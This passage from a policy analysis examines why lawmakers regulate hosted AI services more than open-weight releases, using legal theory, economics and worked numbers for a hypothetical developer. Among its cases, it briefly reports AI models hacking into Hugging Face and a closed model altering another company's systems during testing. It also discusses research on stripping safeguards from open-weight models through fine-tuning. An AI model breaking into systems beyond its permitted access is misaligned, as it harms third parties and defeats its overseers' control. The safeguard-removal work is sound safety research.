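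### Greater capability, industrial policy and chance

Governments may have concentrated on hosted models because those were the most capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones when the White House presented its framework. The summer's most alarming incidents also came from closed developers. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that Anthropic later disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models. Officials who wanted to examine the most dangerous models first would have started with these companies.

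However, capability cannot fully explain the August exemption. A requirement of state-of-the-art capabilities would already leave out weaker open models, so the separate exclusion affects only open models that are capable enough to qualify, and the argument from capability does not apply to those. The change of plan that WIRED reported would correct this flaw, which suggests that capability did matter to officials but that they expressed it badly in the first version of the framework. Capability also does not explain the Italian case, where the blocked chatbot and the available weights were the same model.

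Industrial policy explains the exemption better. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August presentation, during an industry campaign for open weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* similarly suggests that officials wanted more American open models after Chinese ones attracted attention. If this is right, the government exempted open models because it wanted more of them, rather than because it could not test them. But this motive cannot explain the order against Anthropic two months earlier or the Garante's actions.

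Chance is harder to rule out, because there are only three episodes and the two American ones came from the same administration within two months. The three cases also attracted attention because a hosted model was restricted or an open one was spared. The fairest test would be a case in which a government was worried about an open-weight model and had to decide what to do.

Chinese open-weight models come closest to such a case. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reports that officials also weighed issuing an advisory to discourage use of Chinese developers' models and adding the developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. They had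 not chosen any of these options by August. The order would have put the duty on American cloud companies, the listing would have named particular Chinese firms, and the advisory would not have been binding. Under any of the three, an American who had already downloaded the weights could have kept running them.

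## Why lawmakers aim at companies they can identify

The most obvious reason to regulate hosts is that rules are easier to enforce against them than against people who have already downloaded a model. Lawmakers may also think it unfair to burden people who no longer control a model, expect courts to protect publication more strongly than a service, or want open releases for economic and strategic reasons. These reasons often favor regulating the same companies, so the most useful cases for telling them apart are those where they would lead to different rules.

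### Gatekeepers and local intermediaries

Lawmakers often make one party responsible for stopping another's wrongdoing. Accountants, for instance, can be liable for their clients' frauds, because an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraud that the police know nothing about. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability: liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He thought it likely to succeed only under four conditions:

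- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it;
- gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons, such as their reputation, to prevent it;
- gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoers;
- legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

A host meets Kraakman's last condition fairly well because it sees accounts and requests. It meets the third less well because a customer it bans can download an open-weight model instead. Open releases therefore weaken the case for relying on hosts as gatekeepers, even though hosts remain the easiest parties to regulate. A publisher of weights can withhold cooperation only before it uploads the file. Kraakman's conditions support a duty at that stage if tests can reveal a serious danger at reasonable cost.

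In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained how governments control online activity from abroad. A government that cannot punish a foreign website can pressure local intermediaries, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. In 2002, for example, New York's attorney general got Citibank and PayPal to stop processing certain payments to online casinos. Such control doesn't need to be perfect, because making an activity harder discourages most people.

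Goldsmith and Wu's account predicts that governments will place duties on local hosts, distribution platforms and cloud companies. Berlin's request that Apple and Google consider removing DeepSeek's app fits that prediction. But discouraging most people is enough only when the harm depends on how many people take part, as it does with gambling. If one determined person with a downloaded model could cause a disaster, a government would need to act before anyone uploaded the model.

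### Regulation before harm or liability after it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful. Under liability, a company pays after it causes harm, while under regulation it must take precautions beforehand. Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it tends to cost less to administer because courts act only when harm occurs.

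Suppose Larkfield has assets of $50 million and plans to publish a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $3 million precaution that removes the risk is worthwhile for society. But Larkfield can lose no more than its $50 million, so its expected liability is only $500,000, or $250,000 if victims could trace the harm to its model only half the time. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives Larkfield little financial reason to take the precaution, but a rule could require it before Larkfield publishes the model.

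Both of Shavell's reasons for regulation apply strongly to open-weight releases. A small developer can publish a very capable model but may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and victims may struggle to identify a modified copy. A large host has more money and keeps records that investigators can use. His theory therefore predicts stricter rules before an open release than before a hosted one, at least for models that could cause very large harms. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and checking every release would be expensive, so there is good reason to leave weaker models alone.

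The difficulty of enforcement explains why a publisher of open weights has few duties after release, but not why a rule would exempt a dangerous model from testing before release.

### Duties that match knowledge and control

The fairness argument bases responsibility on what each party can know and do. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, applies this to open weights. The model's developer controls training, testing and release, while a distribution platform controls its checks on uploaded files. A company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

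Buytaert compares this with Drupal. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal's software, the project is not responsible merely because it published the code. It cannot control its users, but it is still responsible for its own decisions, such as how it handles security flaws. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while preparing a fix, then tells website owners to upgrade.

The fairness principle sometimes requires lawmakers to do what is inconvenient, so it is more than a matter of convenience. Suppose an anonymous stranger strips the safeguards from Larkfield's model and uses it for fraud. Larkfield has an office and a bank account, so fining it would be convenient. Under the principle, though, the government must first ask whether Larkfield could have foreseen and prevented the fraud, and it must hold the stranger responsible even if the police may never find them. California's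 ban on deleting watermarks follows this principle, even though the ban may be hard to enforce.

Slater makes a similar argument about open-source software and doesn't want a general exemption for it. He cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity but creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards".

A developer can reasonably have duties over its choice to release a model's weights, but not over what happens afterward, when it no longer controls them. Buytaert accepts that releasing a very dangerous model could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". But he would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen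 no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

### Encryption code and the law on publication

The First Amendment may protect open releases, which gives American lawmakers another reason to be cautious about restricting them. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a sensitive export and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, treating source code as a form of expression and finding that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

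Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a more lasting ruling in 2000. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government could still regulate what code does, if the regulation served a substantial interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary. The two cases make it harder for the government to restrict the publication of code, but they do not rule out all restrictions.

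A ban on publication faces closer scrutiny than most conditions on a service. Judges presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional, because it keeps material from the public, often before a court has examined it. A duty to report incidents or keep records mainly regulates how a company operates, but other conditions on a service can affect speech, particularly if they control what a chatbot may discuss. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI output is nobody's protected speech, but that rules burdening tools for speaking or listening still receive some First Amendment review.

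Stout thinks courts are most likely to uphold restrictions on services and transactions. He points out that judges blocked parts of the government's 2020 TikTok restrictions under US sanctions law's exemption for informational materials, which could also protect a free model file. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) similarly sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

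Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights as it protects source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. An opposing article in Lawfare contends that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. On that view, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts would often apply a more lenient test, which a restriction on models with hazardous capabilities could pass.

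Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for a rule about dangerous capabilities, since nobody can read billions of parameters as they would read a program. It is less persuasive when researchers publish weights so that others can study them. A rule limited to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability would be easier to defend than one requiring a licence for all weights.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, illustrates what such protections usually involve. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected.

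If these protections applied to weights, they would help a developer whose application an agency might otherwise delay indefinitely. But they could conflict with the reversibility principle, because an agency that had to prove danger might lose if the tests were inconclusive, and the developer could then publish the weights. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring the developer to submit test results while still requiring the government to justify any refusal.

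Speech law best explains narrower rules, such as the exclusion of published technology from US export controls. It is probably not the main cause of the broader pattern, because China's Interim Measures also do not cover published weights, even though Chinese developers have no constitutional protection comparable to the First Amendment. California's legislators are bound by the First Amendment, but they still passed a bill in 2024 that would have prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases.

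### The July 2026 letter and the interests behind openness

Some lawmakers may spare open-weight models because they want more of them. On July 24, 2026, companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter asking American policymakers to promote open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

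Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had drawn attention, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. According to Buytaert, Amodei called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

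The letter argues that open weights let smaller organisations use advanced AI without training their own models, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. It acknowledges that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Its signatories ask the government to fund computing power for startups and researchers, avoid "premature restrictions" and base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

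The arguments about competition and defence are serious, but many signatories would also profit from more open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers. Stout describes the general strategy as commoditising a complement, which means making one product cheap so that demand rises for another. A ban on open weights would also serve private interests, because it would protect a few closed developers from cheaper rivals. The signatories' arguments may still be right, but their commercial interest makes the length of the list weak evidence that open releases are safe. Their request to wait for demonstrated harm also suits hosted models better, since a host can still withdraw a model once the harm appears.

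Governments have strategic interests as well. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells products around them and gains influence as others come to depend on them. Such interests don't always favour openness. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Two days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over the alleged copying of American models.

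An explanation that can account for both support and restriction is hard to disprove. It is most convincing when a rule distinguishes between models by nationality or commercial value rather than danger. The Trump administration made such a distinction when it encouraged American open models while considering measures against Chinese ones. The July letter may have helped secure the federal testing exemption presented 11 days later, but the timing is weak evidence because the administration had already promoted open weights in 2025.

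### How an exemption changes a developer's choice

Governments can also use exemptions to encourage openness. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. A regulator sets a threshold for openness, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a regulatory cost. The two companies bargain over how to share revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

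Qiu and colleagues represent openness by ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If revenue equals the model's final performance, the developer's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, and ε measures the reputational benefit of openness. The next two terms are the costs of preparing an open release and of hosting, with c as the rate of hosting cost. The developer pays p, the regulatory cost, only if ω is below the threshold. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, whose best choice is:

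α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

An example shows why the same exemption can affect two developers differently. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the regulatory cost is 0.02, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. For simplicity, the revenue share stays fixed.

| Initial performance | Developer's payoff if closed | Developer's payoff at the threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.034 | Open the model |
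| 1 | 0.470 | −0.150 | Keep it closed and pay |

The weaker model earns little by itself, so avoiding even a small regulatory cost makes it worthwhile for its developer to release it openly. The specialist then raises the model's performance from 0.1 to about 0.29. The developer of the stronger model already earns enough from it to accept the cost.

In the full game, the companies renegotiate their shares, and Qiu and colleagues find three main outcomes. For weak models, regulation can leave both companies better off. For stronger models, it can increase openness and improvement, but the specialist gains while the developer loses. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer stays closed and the regulation only imposes costs. A very high threshold combined with a very high penalty can drive the developer out of the market.

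These results suggest that the EU's documentation exemption is more likely to influence developers of weaker models than leading ones. The Act removes the exemption for models above the systemic-risk threshold, so their developers lose this incentive to release them openly. However, the game has only two players, reduces openness to one number, and generally treats more openness and higher performance as beneficial. It leaves out the safety risks of greater performance and people who remove a model's safeguards. The game can help a regulator predict how an exemption will affect business decisions, but not judge whether an open release is safe enough.

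### Which explanation fits which rule

Different kinds of rule have different likely causes, and several causes can support the same rule.

| Kind of rule | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, filtering and reporting by services | Enforcement, supported by fairness | Hosts are identifiable and can perform the duties |
| Shutdown duties limited to copies a developer controls | Fairness | The duty ends where control ends |
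| US export exclusion for published technology | Speech law | Publication receives special constitutional protection |
| EU documentation exemption for smaller open models | Interests, with transparency as the stated reason | The exemption rewards openness, although hosts and publishers could both write the documents |
| US testing exemption and China's proposed automatic licence for open releases | Interests | Governments could review the models before release but want more openness |

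The last row departs furthest from the reversibility principle. Enforcement and fairness are both reasons to check a dangerous model before its weights become public, and speech law mainly affects how a government may carry out that check. Anyone defending an exemption at this stage therefore has to argue instead that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk of an irreversible mistake.

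## When an irreversible release should need more evidence

In the 1970s, economists studied how to weigh benefits against the risk of an irreversible mistake, usually in decisions about building on natural land. Their results support requiring more evidence for a less reversible release, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions also determine how serious it is for a rule to cover hosted services but not open weights.

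### The value of waiting for information

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could delay the road and still build it later, but they could not get the forests back after building it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

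An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that building the road now brings a benefit of 1 this year. From next year, the road will be worth either 10 more than the forest or 6 less, with equal chances, and a study due in a year will reveal which. Building now is worth 3 on average, 1 from this year and 2 from later years. A planner who forgets about the study will value waiting at only 2 and build now. But a planner who waits for the study can build only if it favours the road. Waiting is then worth half of 10, or 5, so it is better than building now.

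The difference between 5 and 2 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare it to a tax on immediate development. A tax of 3 on building now would lead the forgetful planner to make the right choice.

The value of waiting comes entirely from what is learned in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that a decision maker who will learn nothing gains nothing by postponing. The OECD likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn for waiting to have this value. Even when all three are present, waiting may still be wrong. Arrow and Fisher denied that irreversible actions are always mistakes. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, they wrote, "which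 are then balanced against costs in the usual way". According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer may have reason to wait if it can learn more first. It can test the model privately, offer it as a hosted service, or watch what people do with rival hosted models of similar ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months, which would give that much warning of new dangers. A developer that has no useful tests to run and expects no new information has no reason to delay on these grounds.

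### A release rule with numbers

A simple rule for releasing a model compares its benefits with its expected harm:

release if B > p × H

B is the benefit of the release, p is the chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and H is the harm the release would cause if the model has one. Release is worthwhile only if p is no higher than B divided by H. Harm that nobody can stop lasts longer, so an irreversible release has a larger H, which lowers the limit on p.

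Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that Larkfield's model would cause $100 million of harm a month if it were dangerous. If Larkfield hosted the model, it would notice the problem and end access after half a month. If it published the weights, the harm would continue for 24 months, until better defences made the model harmless. Suppose also that publishing the weights would bring somewhat greater benefits than hosting.

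| | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | 20 | 30 |
| Harm if the model is dangerous (H) | 50 | 2,400 |
| Highest acceptable chance of danger (B ÷ H) | 40% | 1.25% |
| Expected harm if p is 5% | 2.5 | 120 |
| Decision at 5% without a test | Release | Do not release |

If Larkfield's experts put p at 5%, the hosted service can go ahead at once, but the open release needs more evidence. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models like Larkfield's, 50 would be dangerous. The test would catch 40 of them and pass the other 10, along with all 950 safe models. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 960 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.04%, which is just below 1.25%, so Larkfield could publish the weights. A law that required the test only for hosted services would leave out the open release, where the result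 affects the decision.

The test only narrowly justifies publishing. If it caught 75% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower p only to about 1.3%, and Larkfield should not publish. The rule also compares each release only with no release. After the model passes the test, the open release has an expected net value of 30 − 25 = 5, while hosting the same model is worth about 19.5. Publishing beats hosting only if p is below about 0.43%. Lowering p from 5% to that level would require a test that catches about 92% of dangerous models.

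The example also shows why it matters who estimates p. If Larkfield believed p was 1% and the regulator 5%, they would agree about the hosted service, since both figures are far below 40%. They would disagree about the open release, which Larkfield would value at 30 − 24 = 6 and the regulator at 30 − 120 = −90. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse this kind of disagreement, assuming that developers are more optimistic than society. They find that ordinary taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the best outcome, because the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes. A regulator with the power to limit or refuse a release does not need that information.

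CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* objects that the decision to publish weights rests solely on developers' judgment. This is largely true, but overstated for the largest models in the EU, whose developers must assess systemic risks.

Some open-weight developers accept that an irreversible release should need more evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. Publication also gives the model to everyone at once, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for people who could not do it themselves.

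Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can withstand the harm, which the rule includes in H. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, after hospitals have improved their computer security. Open release can help with those improvements by giving defenders the model, but this reduces the danger only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

### If a similar model is coming anyway

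Suppose another company will publish a comparable open model in five months whatever Larkfield does. Larkfield's release would then add only five months of harm, so H falls from 2,400 to 500 and the highest acceptable p rises from 1.25% to 6%. If p is 5%, Larkfield could publish without a test.

This argument from marginal risk can justify lighter rules for many open releases. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a long review of the next one achieves little. Tse and colleagues would therefore base the level of scrutiny on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level standard evaluations, and one well below them only light checks. However, they note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so a developer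 that cites marginal risk may not have measured it.

We also have to count benefits the same way as harms. The 6% threshold assumes that Larkfield's release still brings its full benefit of 30, which makes sense if most of the benefit comes early. If the benefit instead comes evenly over 24 months, users would get most of it from the rival's model anyway. Larkfield's release would then add only 5/24 of 30, or 6.25. Dividing this by 500 gives 1.25%, the original threshold. A comparable model on the way therefore justifies relaxing the test only if it replaces a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

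Developers can also use each other as an excuse to publish. If Larkfield publishes because a rival will do so in five months, and the rival publishes because Larkfield is about to, neither release is inevitable. A single developer may be unable to change its rival's plans, but a lawmaker who can require both companies to run tests can change them. That lawmaker should not treat one company's untested release as a reason to exempt the other. An exemption is easier to justify if the rival is abroad and outside the lawmaker's jurisdiction.

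Comparing each model only with the last one can also let many small increases in risk add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first fixing a level of tolerable risk, then measuring marginal risk against it. The fixed red lines in DeepSeek's short-lived policy were a partial safeguard of this kind. They did not apply to models weaker than the best open one, but such models do not raise the highest level of capability already available.

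### If the benefits last as long as the harm

The first example gave Larkfield's release a single modest benefit while the harm continued for two years. Critics of strict testing could fairly object that a useful open model also keeps bringing benefits. Suppose the benefits also last 24 months, at 20 a month for the hosted service and 30 a month for the open release.

The open release then brings benefits of 720 against possible harm of 2,400, and the highest acceptable p is 30%. The hosted calculation has an extra step because Larkfield would withdraw a dangerous model after half a month and lose the remaining benefits. A safe hosted model brings 480. A dangerous one brings 10 and causes harm of 50, for a net loss of 40. Hosting is worthwhile if:

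(1 − p) × 480 > p × 40

This is true for any p below about 92%. At 5%, both releases are better than no release even without a test, and publishing the untested weights is worth more (720 − 120 = 600) than hosting the untested model (454).

Even if a release is worthwhile without a test, Larkfield may still have good reason to run one, since it might prevent a very damaging mistake. The table shows how much the 80% test would add to each release's expected value at a p of 5%, before subtracting the cost of the test and any delay.

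| Assumptions | Highest acceptable p, hosted | Highest acceptable p, open | Value of the test, hosted | Value of the test, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 40% | 1.25% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Similar open model in five months, full benefit kept | 40% | 6% | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Benefits last 24 months | 92% | 30% | 1.6 | 67.2 |

The test is worth more before the open release in every row, including the two in which Larkfield could publish without it. In the last row, the test would stop 40 dangerous open releases in every 1,000, each with a net harm to society of 1,680. This supports a weaker but more robust version of the reversibility principle. Greater irreversibility usually makes a given test more valuable, but it does not always mean that a developer must prove safety before publishing.

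A hosted release can also be hard to reverse in practice if nobody notices the harm. If Larkfield took six months to discover that its hosted model was dangerous, H in the first example would rise from 50 to 600. The highest acceptable p would fall to about 3.3%, and the hosted service would need a test too. The case for releasing hosted models on less evidence therefore depends on hosts watching for misuse and acting on it.

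### The charge against rules for hosts alone

Critics argue that regulating only what is easy to regulate can undercut the reversibility principle, because it leaves the larger risk untested and rewards developers for choosing the release that nobody can undo.

In criticizing the US testing framework, MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from rigorous testing just because Meta was planning, in August 2026, to publish its weights. The previous version, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because an outside tester had misconfigured the system, and the model then altered another company's systems. If anything, the plan to publish the weights is a reason to test version 1.2 more thoroughly, because Meta could take version 1.1 offline after an accident but could not recall version 1.2 after releasing it.

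The second complaint is that a testing duty that applies only to hosts gives developers a reason to publish their models. Suppose Larkfield expects to earn 6 from hosting its model and 4 from publishing it, mostly through reputation and related services. A duty that costs 3 would cut its hosting earnings to 3, so it would publish instead. In the first example, society would then get an untested open release worth −90 rather than an untested hosted service worth 17.5. Testing a hosted model gains society at most 1.2, so the rule would do more harm than good if it pushed more than about one developer in 90 from hosting to publishing.

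This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If benefits last 24 months, an untested open release is worth more than an untested hosted one, and a rule that encouraged Larkfield to publish would help society. How many developers would switch is also unclear. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, the developers most likely to switch are those with weaker models, which are probably less dangerous. The first complaint is therefore stronger than the second for the most capable models.

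### Rules with other aims

One reply is that rules for hosts often address harms that hosting itself causes. Italy's order against DeepSeek, for example, protected users' personal data. For that harm, H is lower for the open release than for the hosted service, so under the release rule there is no reason to demand more evidence before publication. China's Interim Measures similarly focus mainly on content that reaches the public. It would be unfair to criticise these rules for failing to prevent cyberattacks, but a country that has only such rules still needs another one for dangerous capabilities.

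The reply does not work for a rule meant to find dangerous capabilities. The US framework tests for cyber capabilities, and an open model with such a capability could do at least as much damage as a hosted one. China's proposed automatic licence for open releases has the same weakness, since it would apparently cover even AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

### Partial coverage

Another reply is that testing some models is better than testing none. If the most capable models are hosted, a rule for hosts covers the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities, and it can give regulators experience before they extend it. In the first example, testing the hosted model has positive value if few developers switch to publishing weights. The value is smaller if customers the host turns away can switch to a comparable open model.

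MacCarthy also defends partial enforcement, but argues that the rules should cover open models. Governments ban guns and pirated films although some people still obtain them. If platforms and cloud companies had to enforce a ban on an open model that failed its safety test, the model would similarly become harder to find. MacCarthy thinks the main obstacle is companies and computers outside US jurisdiction, and suggests that the United States and China cooperate on narrow, shared dangers.

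The example gives a rough idea of how much such a ban could help. Suppose that platforms and cloud companies removed Larkfield's dangerous model after a month and halved the harm for the remaining 23 months. H would fall from 2,400 to 1,250, and the highest acceptable p would rise from 1.25% to 2.4%. Removing the model would be well worthwhile, but if p were 5%, Larkfield would still need to test the model before publishing it.

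The argument that some coverage is better than none therefore supports starting with a rule for hosts, but not permanently exempting open models.

### Evidence from hosting

The strongest reply is that a host with a continuing duty to monitor use and report incidents keeps producing evidence after release. This evidence can replace some of the testing otherwise needed beforehand.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows when this works. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator initially believes that the chance of harm is μ. The more widely people adopt the technology in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to discover any harm, and full adoption reveals it for certain. If the regulator can then withdraw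 the technology, the expected value of full adoption is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the benefit and expected damage in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society receives only if the technology proves safe. The regulator gives that period a weight of δ. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below about 39%. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. The chance to learn from use and then withdraw the technology makes an early release more attractive.

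Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should be more cautious than it would be if no learning were possible. A pessimistic regulator may still allow some adoption to learn from it. But a developer cannot publish weights to only a small part of the world, so the closest equivalent to limited adoption is a hosted service or access for selected users.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption when society learns about the risks over time. In Gans's model, learning depends instead on use. Which model better describes AI depends on the danger. Fisher and Hanemann made the same distinction for land. A company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site contains oil, but biologists can usually study a project's environmental cost without building it. Testers can likewise measure in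 a laboratory whether an AI model helps with steps in making a pathogen, but they are less likely to predict how thousands of fraudsters will combine it with other tools.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, if the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator first requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example. If the first release cannot be reversed, the regulator makes a single decision and permits the release only if its benefit exceeds the expected harm. But a developer of open weights has a better option than this special case allows, because it can host the AI model before publishing the weights.

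Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings because of concerns about misuse. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A rule could require this sequence for the most capable models, so that evidence from hosting could also inform the decision to publish the weights.

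Hosting a model can therefore justify less testing before release, but it is no reason to exempt open releases, because their publishers will see little of what happens afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that irreversibility makes every step before an open release more important.

Evidence from a hosted trial is also incomplete. The host's filters may stop attacks that would succeed against the published model, and skilled attackers may avoid a service that monitors them. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of hosted services as an indirect sign of how people might misuse open models, but acknowledge that this still leaves a gap in the evidence. A trial that exposed only half of all dangerous models would lower Larkfield's p from 5% to about 2.6%, still too high to publish in the first example. Combined with the 80% test,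 it could lower p to about 0.5%, but only if it were as likely to expose dangerous models that the test had missed as those the test had caught.

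## Experiments on what testing before an open release can show

The release rule in the last section was based on the assumption that Larkfield could run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. Developers don't know the detection rates of real tests, and for open weights it isn't obvious which version of the model to test. Experiments since 2025 give some idea of what evidence a developer can produce before publishing, and how much anyone should rely on it.

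### Which version of the model to test

A host can test its model with the filters in place, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards and train it to do better at a particular task. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to know how dangerous someone could cheaply make it.

The difference can be large. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, reports results on a set of long questions about biological threats. The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score gave almost no information about its knowledge. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology scored above the company's approximate baseline of 20% for human experts.

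OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests of an open release should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make to the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

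Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's training methods to try to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

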